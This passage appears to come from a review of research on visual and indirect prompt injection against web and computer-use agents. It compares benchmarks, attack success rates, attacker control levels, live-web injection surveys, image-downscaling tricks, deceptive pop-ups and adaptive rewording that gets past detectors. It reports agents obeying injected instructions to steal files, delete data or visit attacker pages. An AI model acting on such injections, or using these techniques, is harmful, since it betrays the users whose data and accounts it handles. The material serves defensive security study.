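These effects can cancel out. Suppose an agent always reaches the page and has no safeguards. With large screenshots, it sees the comment in 90% of runs, adopts the instruction in 40% of those and completes it in 90% of those, so the attack success rate is 32%. With small screenshots, the three figures are 80%, 50% and 80%, and the rate is again 32%, even though the agent is easier to persuade.

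### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Shrinking an image can also reveal text. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated images that looked harmless at full size but showed the model an instruction once the software shrank them. The images worked against several products that use Google's Gemini models, and in one case the attack sent a user's calendar data to an outside address. Two months later the browser maker Brave reported a related problem that does not depend on shrinking. When users of the Comet browser asked its assistant about a screenshot, the assistant could follow instructions in text too faint for a person to notice. Both companies showed that such attacks can work in real products, but neither measured how often they succeed.

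Zhao, Ji and colleagues measured how the effect depends on image size in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026). They made 300 images of 512×512 pixels, each with a hidden written instruction. They showed each image, at full size and shrunk, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked what text it contained. Another model compared the answers with the hidden instruction. An image counted as a success only if the tested model missed the instruction at full size and reported it at the smaller size.

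| Image shrunk to | s | Average success | Individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 0.13 | 58.75% | 54.3% to 62.7% |
| 128×128 | 0.25 | 17.68% | 7.0% to 30.7% |
| 224×224 | 0.44 | 6.85% | At most 10.7% |
| 336×336 | 0.66 | 5.60% | At most 10.7% |

These rates measure how often the model read an instruction, not how often it obeyed one. They also exclude images that the model could read at both sizes, so they measure only the danger that shrinking adds.

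Ordinary screenshots shrink much less than the images in the first row. Reducing 1920×1080 to 1280×720 gives an s of 0.67, close to the last row. Even a 4K screenshot under the Claude 4.6 limits has an s of 0.37, which falls between the rows for 128 and 224 pixels. This comparison is rough. All the images in the experiment started at the same size, so we can't tell whether the degree of shrinking matters or only the final size. A web page may also display a large picture as a small thumbnail, but then the user sees the shrunken version too.

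Zhao, Ji and colleagues also put the images on web pages and tested two agents on those pages. Each page had both harmless controls and elements the attacker wanted the agent to use.

| Agent | Reported the hidden text, baseline | Reported it, with the images | Acted on it, baseline | Acted, with the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.33% | 67.67% | 2.33% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4o | 12.67% | 30.33% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

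The images made both agents much more likely to notice the instruction, but few runs went further. With 300 cases per agent, the increases in the last two columns amount to five runs for Gemini and six for GPT-4o, which could be due to chance. Of the runs in which Gemini reported the text, 6% included harmful actions both with and without the images, so the images made Gemini notice the text more often but left it about as likely to act on the text once it had.

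Simple image preprocessing did not help. Zhao, Ji and colleagues tried five methods, including compression and blurring, in a separate test on a small open model, and the attack's success rate stayed between 67% and 69%, against 68% with no defence. A detector that compares each image with nine smaller copies, and rejects it if text appears only in the copies, cut the rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attacker adapted the images to the detector for one round, the detector still cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the 110 harmless images in the two tests, though this is too few to rule out occasional false alarms. It also needs ten versions of every image, which would mean a lot of extra processing for an agent that takes a screenshot at each step.

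### Low resolution and misdirected clicks

An older experiment tested clicking instead of reading. In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (2025), Zhao, Chen and Wang tested models that only locate items on a screenshot from a description such as "search box". UGround found the right item in 86.8% of cases at high resolution, but in 70.2% when screenshots were limited to about 200,000 pixels, as many as in a 448×448 image. OS-Atlas's success rate fell from 82.3% to 44.9%.

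The researchers then altered the pixels of the screenshots, too slightly for a person to notice, to make the models click on an area in the top left corner. On a 1920×1080 screen, that area would be about 29 by 29 pixels.

| Model | Clicked the attacker's spot, high resolution | Clicked it, low resolution |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | 0.43% | 3.66% |
| UGround | 9.85% | 23.30% |

Low resolution thus made both models worse at finding the right item and easier to steer to the wrong one. However, the attack required full access to the model's internals and control over the whole screenshot, which a stranger posting a forum comment would not have. Both models are also now outdated. The results show that lower resolution can help an attacker, but the measured rates can't be applied to current agents.

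No published study appears to vary only the resolution in a complete attack on a current agent. Such a study would have to keep the viewport fixed and change only the size of the image that the model receives, because a larger screen would also bring more of the page into view, and the result would mix the two effects.

### Adding a text description of the screen

A harness can avoid some of these problems by sending an accessibility tree along with the screenshot, because shrinking the picture does not blur the text in the tree. Liao and colleagues mostly found that attacks worked less often with the tree than with the screenshot alone, even though the tree lets the agent read them perfectly. Both set-ups were tested in Decoupled mode, which starts on the attack page. The utility figures come from runs with the attack present.

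| Agent | ASR, screenshot only | ASR, with tree | Utility, screenshot only | Utility, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.19% | 54.17% | 79.98% | 76.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.37% | 33.02% | 96.76% | 96.28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.33% | 33.49% | 98.20% | 95.81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.21% | 16.43% | 77.19% | 66.67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.93% | 38.68% | 96.16% | 84.43% |
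| Operator | 7.57% | 8.45% | 76.80% | 60.56% |

Liao and colleagues suggest that agents recognise an injection more easily when they have it as text. The attempt rates fit this explanation. GPT-4o's fell from 92.45% to 79.17% with the tree. Reduced ability cannot explain much of the change for the first three agents, because their utility hardly changed. It might explain more for the computer-use versions of Claude. Their utility dropped by 11 or 12 percentage points, and an agent that fails at more of the user's tasks may also fail at more attacks.

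The two set-ups do not seem to cover the same cases, though. The percentages with the tree all match whole numbers of cases out of totals between 212 and 216, such as 117 of 216 for GPT-4o, while the percentages for screenshots alone fit totals of about 834. The runs with the tree therefore probably covered a quarter of the benchmark, perhaps only one of the four variants of each pair of goals.

The choice of variant can affect the attack success rate more than the tree does. For Operator without checks, the rate fell from 30.89% to 20.66% with the tree. With screenshots alone, it was 41.37% for general user requests and 21.10% for specific ones. If all the runs with the tree used specific requests, the tree made almost no difference. The fall for GPT-4o is stronger evidence that the tree helped, because its rate with screenshots alone was above 60% in all four variants. The computer-use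 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had a lower rate with the tree than in any variant without it. For both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the change is so small that the selection of cases could explain it.

Another experiment by Liao and colleagues suggests that text makes attacks easier to recognise for some models but not others. They asked several OpenAI models to detect the injections in 50 cases, from either the tree or the screenshot. GPT-4o detected 8% from the tree and 30% from the screenshot, while GPT-4.1 detected 28% from the tree and 2% from the screenshot.

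An accessibility tree, like a viewport, can leave out part of a page. In CUA-HandCrafted, the harness cuts the tree off after 4,000 characters, so an injection near the end of a long page might never reach the model as text. Saban considered whether this cutoff explained why the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed. It could not explain all of the failures, because in one set of 40 runs the injected content came at the start of the page and every attack still failed.

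## Where the injected content sits and who could have put it there

In the forum example, the attacker can write a comment but can't change anything else on the page. Other tests give the attacker more control, such as over a pop-up, a hidden form field or every pixel. This makes more kinds of attack possible, but fewer people have that much control over a given site. Two attack success rates are therefore hard to compare if one attacker can only post comments and the other owns the site.

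### Four levels of control

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that detect injections, divides attackers into two groups. A malicious user can post content to a site, such as a comment or product listing. A website owner can change anything on the page, and the paper counts someone who has hacked the site as an owner.

A division into two groups has no clear place for an advertiser, who controls a slot on someone else's page. It also doesn't cover someone who can alter every page the agent opens, for example through a malicious browser extension. Adding these two cases gives a scale with four levels.

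WASP and RedTeamCUA require the least attacker control, because their attackers only write posts, messages or shared files. VWA-Adv is at the same level. Its attacker is a seller who uploads a product photo with slightly altered pixels, which make the agent's captioning software produce a misleading caption. EIA requires more control, because its attacker must add a nearly transparent element to the page to collect personal details that the agent types in. WebInject changes the pixels of the whole page, and its attacker must also have access to the agent's model. Liao and colleagues group DoomArena, a framework for testing web agents, with EIA because both assume the attacker has full control of the page.

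The best-known pop-up attack fits either of the top two levels, depending on how it is built. The original researchers edited the pop-ups into the agent's screenshots, which a real attacker could do only by interfering with what the agent sees. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the attack in the page's source code, where a site owner could put it.

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | Real-world counterpart | Tests |
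|---|---|---|---|
| User of a site | A comment, message, file or picture | A stranger in a forum thread | WASP, RedTeamCUA, VWA-Adv, VPI-Bench's emails and messages |
| Advertiser | A slot or pop-up on someone else's page | A company that buys advertising space | VPI-Bench's pop-ups |
| Site owner | The whole page, including its code | A scam shop, or a hacker who has taken over an honest one | EIA, DoomArena, WebInject, rebuilt pop-up attack |
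| Someone who can alter any page | Whatever the agent sees, on every site | The maker of a malicious browser extension | Original pop-up attack |

Liu and colleagues describe the attacker in VPI-Bench inconsistently. Their table of attacks lists a malicious user, but their text describes a website owner. Neither label fits every attack in the benchmark, since an attacker needs only the recipient's address to send an email but needs at least an advertising slot to show a pop-up.

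Attackers with more control do not always have a higher success rate. Liu and colleagues cite rates of up to 97.6% for WASP, whose attacker only writes posts, and up to 70% for EIA, whose attacker controls the page. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different agents and goals, and the WASP figure probably counts all agents that the attack diverted, whether or not they completed the attacker's task. Control also affects whether the attacker needs to give an instruction. EIA's attacker can place a field where the agent is about to type, and only 62 of the 248 EIA texts that Liu and colleagues collected contain an explicit instruction. The detectors they tested largely missed attacks without one. Such attacks also exist at the lowest level of control, where only 94 of 298 VWA-Adv captions contain an explicit instruction.

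### The case for allowing only comments, messages and files

The attacker in RedTeamCUA can add text only where a site normally accepts it from users: in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. The attacker can't change the user's request, the agent's standing instructions or the model. Liao and colleagues argue that real platforms have design standards and access controls that keep outsiders from adding pop-ups or page elements. If so, a test that allows such additions would measure an attack that hardly anyone could carry out.

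This is convincing for large, well-run sites. On Reddit, for example, anyone can post a comment, but adding a hidden form field would require hacking the site.

Agents also visit sites that are not well run. A user who wants the cheapest pair of glasses may send the agent to an unknown shop that the attacker may own. News sites and online shops carry advertisements that their staff did not write. Stronger attackers are thus realistic for shopping and open-ended searches, but much less so for a task that stays within a company's chat system. RedTeamCUA's nine user goals all involve three specific sites, so its restriction suits its tasks, though not a benchmark in which the agent chooses where to shop.

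The restriction to text also leaves out pictures, which many forums and shops let ordinary users upload. VWA-Adv requires only that ability.

Attack completion rates also vary among the places where users can add content. In Decoupled mode, which starts on the page with the attack, Operator without its checks completed 19% of the attacks on file integrity when the instruction was in a forum comment, 49% when it was in a chat message and 54% when it was in a shared file. The attempt rates were 21%, 60% and 59%, so the rate was lowest for comments because the agent attempted fewer of those attacks, not because it was less able to finish them.

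Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust direct messages more than public comments. The wording of the tasks may also contribute. In the chat tasks, the user describes a colleague as an IT specialist and tells the agent to ask him for instructions, which in effect vouches for whatever he writes. If the malicious message comes from the colleague's account, the attacker must be an insider or have taken over the account, both of which are harder to achieve than posting a comment.

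For attacks that steal a file, the agent's ability explains more of the difference. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 27% of the chat cases. On the other two sites, it tried in about half of the cases but never succeeded. Sending someone a file is easier in a chat than through a forum.

### What RedTeamCUA's attacker gets for free

The injected text in RedTeamCUA always matches the user's task, as in the forum example. Liao and colleagues say they chose these high-risk conditions deliberately, and the match may raise the rate considerably. In VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an inbox with malicious emails and varied the user's task. The agent attempted the attack in 97% of cases when the task was to reply to emails and in 17% when it was to summarize them.

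RedTeamCUA's attacker also knows the names of the user's files. Many of the attacks tell the agent to delete or send a particular file, such as contacts.csv, which the researchers put on the machine beforehand. A real attacker would have to guess these names. If an attack succeeds in 40% of test runs, but only one real user in ten has a file with that name in that folder, the attack would succeed against about 4% of real users.

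Liao and colleagues reply that a vague instruction such as "delete a file" would be impossible to score consistently, that the file names they use are common, and that a single lucky guess can do irreversible damage. Some attacks need no guess because they target system folders that exist on every machine of the same type. The name also affects how often agents comply, which is another reason to keep it fixed in a test.

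The remaining simplifications could raise or lower the rate. Each site has only one place for the injection, such as the forum's comments section, but a real attacker could post in many places. The sites also contain no added clutter. In a busy chat, later messages might push the malicious one off the screen, which would protect the user, or they might push a colleague's warning off the screen. Liao and colleagues did not test these effects. They also left out attacks that begin in a desktop program and attacks that begin and end on the web.

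### Pop-ups, emails and messages in VPI-Bench

VPI-Bench covers both of the lower levels, with 306 cases on imitations of five platforms. In the Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News cases (79 each), the malicious instruction appears in a pop-up advertisement. The other cases use emails (46) or Messenger chats (23). The user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's news, while the attacker may want the agent to find a file with bank details and copy them into a form.

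Cao and colleagues tested eight agents in 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. Two versions of Claude ran in Anthropic's computer-use harness, which gave them access to files and the command line. Six models ran in Browser Use, an open-source harness that works only within the browser. In each cell below, the first figure is the attempt rate and the second is the attack success rate, averaged over three runs.

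| Agent | Amazon (pop-up) | Booking.com (pop-up) | BBC (pop-up) | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 48% / 32% | 59% / 37% | 19% / 17% | 59% / 46% | 38% / 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 6% / 4% | 18% / 12% | 1% / 0% | 54% / 51% | 46% / 45% |
| GPT-5, Browser Use | 100% / 96% | 100% / 84% | 100% / 96% | 80% / 77% | 57% / 50% |
| GPT-4o, Browser Use | 100% / 88% | 100% / 84% | 95% / 49% | 67% / 60% | 45% / 40% |
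| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Browser Use | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 96% | 23% / 17% | 42% / 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Browser Use | 100% / 96% | 100% / 84% | 95% / 84% | 87% / 73% | 57% / 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Browser Use | 100% / 74% | 98% / 86% | 100% / 88% | 63% / 53% | 50% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Browser Use | 100% / 79% | 100% / 75% | 100% / 82% | 80% / 70% | 57% / 42% |

The more dangerous location depended on the agent. In Browser Use, pop-ups diverted every model almost every time, while emails and messages did so less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the computer-use harness was more vulnerable to emails and messages, where it tried to carry out the injected instructions in about half of the attacks, compared with about 8% for pop-ups. It explicitly recognised the attack in about two thirds of the pop-up cases on Booking.com and the BBC, whereas on Email both versions of Claude did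 so in less than 16% of cases.

The computer-use agents faced the 219 cases that require access to the computer, and Browser Use faced the 87 that need only a browser. The difference between the two groups' results therefore reflects the attacks as well as the agents and their harnesses.

The page design may also have raised the pop-up rates. The researchers made the shopping and news pages from screenshots of the real sites, placed the pop-up on top, and sent the agent to the real site after it interacted with the pop-up. If that was the only way forward, an agent that ignored the pop-up could not do the user's task. Most real advertisements sit beside the content or have a button to close them.

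A pop-up's success also depended on the site it appeared on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the computer-use harness attempted 59% of the attacks on Booking.com but only 19% on the BBC. Cao and colleagues point out that summarising news doesn't require access to the user's files, and that such pop-ups are unusual on the BBC.

The position of the malicious text within the inbox or chat had no consistent effect. Moving it from the first item the agent would see to the last made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more vulnerable and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less vulnerable.

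### The same pages with newer models

Saban ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on VPI-Bench's public pages in 2026, with 25 runs for each model. A run counted as compromised if the agent went to an outside address that served the attacker's goal, typed something like a password or access key, or submitted the form in the pop-up. The agent was compromised in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups (3%) and in 5 of 20 runs with emails or chat messages (25%).

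In all six compromised runs, the agent went to the outside address but did not type any credentials, so the attacks were attempted but not completed. They led to real services such as Google Drive, whose login pages stopped the agents. An attacker who used a fake login page might have got further.

Saban concludes that newer models have largely stopped pop-up attacks, while malicious text inside emails and messages still works. The numbers are small for such a conclusion. If the two locations were equally dangerous, the probability of a difference this large would be about 3% by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. One more compromised pop-up run would have raised that to about 10%.

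Saban links the gap to safety training between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. But at least part of the gap probably predates that training, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already resisted pop-ups far better than emails and messages in Cao and colleagues' computer-use tests. The low pop-up rate is still good evidence that results near 100% from 2025 no longer describe the leading models. It doesn't show that an agent that reads its user's mail is similarly resistant.

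### Does an injection have to look realistic?

Researchers who restrict attackers to comments and messages usually do so for realism. Realism can also mean that the injected content looks as if it belongs on the page. In *MIRAGE*, a study of phone agents, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this second kind of realism makes attacks more successful. The study appeared in May and is unrelated to a June 2026 study of web agents with the same name.

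They started with 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Software located the areas that ordinary users can fill, such as reviews and profile texts, and wrote a lure to suit each one. An image model then drew the lure into the screenshot in the app's style. This produced 1,111 test images covering 11 kinds of attacker goal. In each test, the agent received one image and a user's goal, and chose one action. The attack succeeded if that action was the one the attacker wanted. Success rates ranged from 23.0% for the largest of three Qwen3-VL models to 30.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

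For 200 of the images, Guo and colleagues compared a language model's realism rating with the share of the five agents that the image fooled. The two were uncorrelated (Spearman's ρ = −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Images that fooled at least three agents and images that fooled at most one had the same average realism rating of 4.29 out of 5.

The result is useful to defenders, because a filter that rejects odd-looking content would not single out the attacks most likely to work. It is weaker evidence that realism makes no difference, because nearly all the images came from a process designed to make them plausible, so the comparison includes few crude ones. The ratings were also unreliable, which pulls a correlation towards zero even when a real relationship exists. Three people who rated a mixed set of images agreed only slightly more than they would by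 chance (Krippendorff's α = 0.15), and the language model's ratings matched theirs only loosely.

Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that fitting the text to its surroundings does help the attacker. They replaced the tailored texts with one fixed text per goal, which read like a system notice and looked out of place in a review or a profile. The attack success rate fell from 33% to 21% for GPT-4o-mini and from 24% to 10% for the largest Qwen model.

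The finding is also limited because each test uses a single screenshot, which can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake at the next step or whether the attacker would reach a harmful result. Guo and colleagues also did not run the agents on the unaltered screenshots. Some of the recorded attack successes may therefore be ordinary errors, particularly since each user goal had to leave an area of user content as a plausible alternative target.

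The study also provides no evidence about the first kind of realism, because every attack in it assumes the same ability to post content. We therefore can't use it to judge whether a comment is more or less dangerous than an advertisement or a hostile site.

### Injections found on the live web

At least four groups have searched for injections that other people had planted. The largest published count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections at 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then reviewed the matches by hand, some of them in groups, to remove tutorials and news articles that only quoted such phrases. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million.

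They also determined who had placed each one:

| Who placed the injection | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone who supplied content, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user who wrote a comment or similar | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

The table's counts overstate the support for tests that give the attacker a whole site, because an operator who copies one line onto every page adds thousands of injections, while a user's comment adds one. Counted by host, injections in comments and similar posts appear on 81 of 285 hosts, or 28%.

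Most of the operators also had aims other than theft. After adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 injections, some with several aims. The most common aim, in 8,894 cases, was to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. In 4,093 cases the aim was to protect personal data or copyright, and in 3,096 it was to reveal whether a visitor was an AI. Only 157 injections were meant to make the AI run a harmful command, and 13 were meant to extract secrets.

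Many of these injections could not affect an agent that works from screenshots. About half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but the browser doesn't display. Others were in hidden code or in text too small or faint to read. The main targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised affected pages. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

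Google described a similar search in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). It scanned several editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for typical injection phrases. It then used Gemini to classify the matches by purpose, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete the visitor's files. It considered most of these experiments or pranks by individual site owners and saw few signs of the advanced methods that security researchers have published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or hundreds.

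Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, was more alarmed, writing in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) that attackers were already using injections as weapons. Its evidence comes from the company's own monitoring of web traffic and pages, again without a total. The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), destruction of data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The team counted 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the instructions, and 37.8% of the injections were in plain, visible text, which an agent could read from a screenshot.

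Unit 42 describes 12 cases in detail, several of which could be used against an agent with access to a payment account. One page tells the agent to buy running shoes, another to make a donation, and a third to send $5,000 through PayPal. The most elaborate case, a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security company Forcepoint, reports live injections with similar aims, including financial fraud and the theft of access keys.

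Unit 42 and Google disagree more about what the findings mean than about what is on the web. Both found destructive instructions on live pages, and even a crude instruction can do damage if an agent with enough access obeys it. The cases also show that hostile site owners exist outside benchmarks, and the scam advertisement is malicious content that someone wanted to place through an advertising system.

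The searches provide much less information about the attackers in RedTeamCUA. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and, as Google notes, most social media, and it contains no private emails, company chats or shared documents. Searching for typical phrases is also more likely to find blunt injections that tell an AI to ignore its instructions. It could miss a comment that presents a harmful command as an installation step, even on a public forum, because the comment may not contain any of those phrases.

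## How the injected content is worded and how often the attacker may try

A model can easily recognise an injection by the same phrases that make it easy to find on the web. Once researchers publish an attack, developers can train their next model to refuse similar text, but an attacker can reword it in a few minutes. If a test keeps the published wording, attacks may succeed less often against newer models only because those models have learned the phrases.

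Whole benchmarks become outdated in the same way. Anthropic used to report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. According to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed, a new benchmark replaced it in 2026 because Claude models had nearly perfect scores on the old one.

An adaptive attack avoids this problem because the attacker revises the text based on how the agent or its defence behaved on earlier tries. The result then depends on how many tries the attacker gets and what it learns from them.

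### Hand-written attacks on two newer models

Saban built CUA-HandCrafted (June 2026) to test whether the attacks in earlier papers still work when written by hand from the published descriptions. The benchmark has eight invented websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, and 24 multi-step tasks. Its 56 attack templates include hidden text, pop-ups and altered form labels. Each template contains a marker, such as an invented web address or employee number, and a program checks whether the agent opens or types it.

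The benchmark's 793 runs include many on older models and on very short tasks:

| Runs | Models | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 564 on single-step reading tasks | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | 6.16% and 6.88% |
| 71 on multi-step tasks | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | One, against GPT-4o, which could not do the tasks anyway |
| 158 on multi-step tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Two, both on a task that Saban excludes |

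Almost all the successes on single-step tasks came from notices telling the agent that its task was already complete, which made it stop early.

For the two newer models, Saban excludes 18 runs in which the agent had to look up a bank balance and reports 0 successful attacks in the remaining 140, with a 95% confidence interval extending up to 2.60%. The exclusion is debatable, because the reason given is that the scoring program's expected balance was out of date, which affects only whether the user's task counts as done. In two of the excluded runs, one for each model, the agent stopped after a notice that the task was complete, as the attacker wanted. Including the 18 runs gives a rate of 2 in 158, or 1.3%, with an upper limit of 4.49%. The 140 runs also appear to include four without any attack, but leaving them out raises the upper limit only to about 2.7%.

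The evidence about any particular technique is much more limited. Only 40 runs imitate attacks from earlier papers, and in 12 of those the agent also failed at the user's task. No attack succeeded in the other 28, but with so few runs the true attack success rate could be as high as 12%.

Saban also varied the agent's standing instructions. The attacks on Sonnet 4.6 failed even when those instructions told the model to follow any notices it saw on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training rather than from warnings in its instructions, which is reasonable for attacks worded like these.

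### Optimised wording as an explanation for older rates

Saban also audited six earlier papers, including WASP, RedTeamCUA and MUZZLE, whose headline rates reach 98%. By Saban's count, four of the six papers attacked models that have since been retired and did not release their optimised attack text, so nobody can repeat their measurements exactly. The audit's own table supports a lower count, because it lists only WASP's target as wholly unavailable and the others as still at least partly available.

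Saban attributes the gap between these rates and his own to optimisation, in which a program searches for wording that works. RL-Hammer, a method from 2025, trains one language model to attack another and rewards it for each success. This training does not keep the attacks close to ordinary language, so they can look unlike anything in the target's safety training. Saban cites RL-Hammer success rates of 98% on GPT-4o, 72% on GPT-5 and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

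Saban tested the explanation with a small automated attack. It added a random string of word fragments to a hand-written injection, ran the agent, and changed half of the best string so far for the next try. The attack made five tries at each of ten combinations of task and injection on both models, and none of the 100 runs succeeded.

That result is weak evidence about optimised wording, because the program made only five tries and scored each one 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Since no try succeeded, every string scored 0, and the program had no way to separate promising strings from useless ones, so it was in effect guessing. Saban acknowledges that a stronger attacker might succeed, but also argues in advance that either outcome would support the explanation, so the experiment couldn't have counted against it.

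Optimisation also does not explain all of the older attack success rates. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) that people wrote the text of WASP's attacks. The well-known pop-up attack varied a single template. These attacks worked on older models without any search for unusual wording.

Changes in the models probably explain much of the gap. Saban quotes a comparison from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reports the model's pre-release tests. An automated attacker succeeded in 49.36% of browser scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes this type of attacker as adaptive, trying and combining many techniques known to work, so Sonnet 4.6 must have learned to resist more than a few published phrases.

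Hand-written text can still defeat the same models when they work as programming agents. Saban tested them in a setup where the agent loads a file of working instructions at the start of a session. One hand-written malicious file succeeded in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6, while two others failed in all 80. On GPT-5.4, the most effective file succeeded in 79 of 100 runs. Saban attributes the difference between settings to developers training their models mainly against attacks placed in web pages. It may also arise because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in such a file but not those in a forum comment.

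### Pop-ups that look innocent

The pop-ups in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, AdaptiveVPI (November 2026), ask the agent to prove that it is human, sign in again, or allow notifications or a browser extension. The benchmark contains no openly malicious instructions. The button in the pop-up leads to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a page that requests permission. The button's destination is in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

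Zhang and colleagues combined six pop-ups, three destinations and ten imitated websites to make 180 pages. They made a set for each of two kinds of agent, or 360 pages in all. One kind receives only screenshots and clicks on coordinates. The other also receives a numbered list of the page's buttons and fields. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

The benchmark measures success at three levels:

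- Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
- Compromise means that it requests the file, types something into the sign-in form or grants the permission.

The levels show where an attack stops. With no defence, the agent that reads page elements always reached the attacker's sign-in or permission page, but did nothing there in 15.3% of runs. Download attacks have no attacker's page to visit, so they count only towards compromise. The compromise rate can therefore be higher than the engagement rate.

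For the adaptive attack, Qwen3-VL-8B also rewrote the pop-ups. It received a description of the defence and feedback after each failed try, and had up to ten attempts per page, including one with the original pop-up. Zhang and colleagues then tested the selected page in three new runs, so a lucky success during the search did not count.

| Compromise rate | Screenshots only | With page elements |
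|---|---|---|
| Original pop-ups, no defence | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Original pop-ups, average over defences | 78.2% | 81.4% |
| Revised pop-ups, average over the same defences | 91.87% | 91.99% |

The original pop-ups already worked about nine times in ten on an undefended agent, so revising them accounts for only a small part of the final 92% success rate. Revision raised the average success rate by 14 percentage points for one agent and 11 for the other, and much of that increase came against the few defences that had worked at first. With SnapGuard, a program that looks for injections in screenshots, the rate rose from 24.3% to 78.3% for the screenshot agent and from 15.9% to 80.6% for the other.

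Revision also made the pop-ups more persuasive. Three detectors had raised no alarm on the original pages, so revision could not have raised the rate by evading them. With these detectors in place, the rate still rose from 89.3% to between 94.3% and 95.9% for the agent that reads page elements.

The innocent wording made a larger difference to some defences. WARD-2B, a model trained to spot malicious pages, stopped every openly malicious pop-up from VPI-Bench that Zhang and colleagues scored for compromise. With the innocent-looking originals, compromise rates for the two agents were still 91.5% and 87.0%. When they retrained WARD-2B on those pages, both rates fell to zero, but it then raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other agent. It had apparently learned to reject this kind of pop-up in general, which is unsurprising because the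 harmful and harmless versions look much alike on screen.

Some features of the design raise the rates. Each pop-up has only one button, so an agent that declines to click it has few ways to continue with the user's task. Typing any text into the sign-in form counts as compromise, even if the agent reveals no real password. A person could also easily click on such a notice, and the attack resembles the deceptive buttons that other researchers test separately from injections.

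All the models in the study are small, too. Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B in at least two of three runs and tried them, unchanged, on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Average compromise rates were between 83.9% and 94.7%. An attacker can therefore prepare a page on one model and use it against another, but the study doesn't show that this would work on a leading commercial model. The AdaptiveVPI and Saban studies used different models, wording and attackers, and nobody has run AdaptiveVPI's pages on Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, so AdaptiveVPI doesn't contradict Saban's result of zero.

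### Fixed and revised attacks on the same models

*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same 576 cases, in which agents work mainly through software tools instead of a screen. The simplest attack states the attacker's goal in a single instruction. A more elaborate one spreads the goal over several steps that the researchers wrote in advance. The adaptive attack uses an automated attacker, also called Conartist, which revises its approach after each failure and gets up to three tries.

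| Model | Single instruction | Fixed, several steps | Conartist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 2.95% | 32.12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 5.56% | 22.92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 5.21% | 21.35% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 2.08% | 17.19% |

The zeros cover 2,304 combinations of model and case. Anyone who tested these models only with blunt instructions would conclude that they were practically immune.

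Revision explains only part of the difference, because Conartist also plans its deception differently. On Qwen3.5-Plus, its first try succeeded in 15.63% of cases, five times the rate of the fixed multi-step attack. Two more tries roughly doubled Conartist's success rate.

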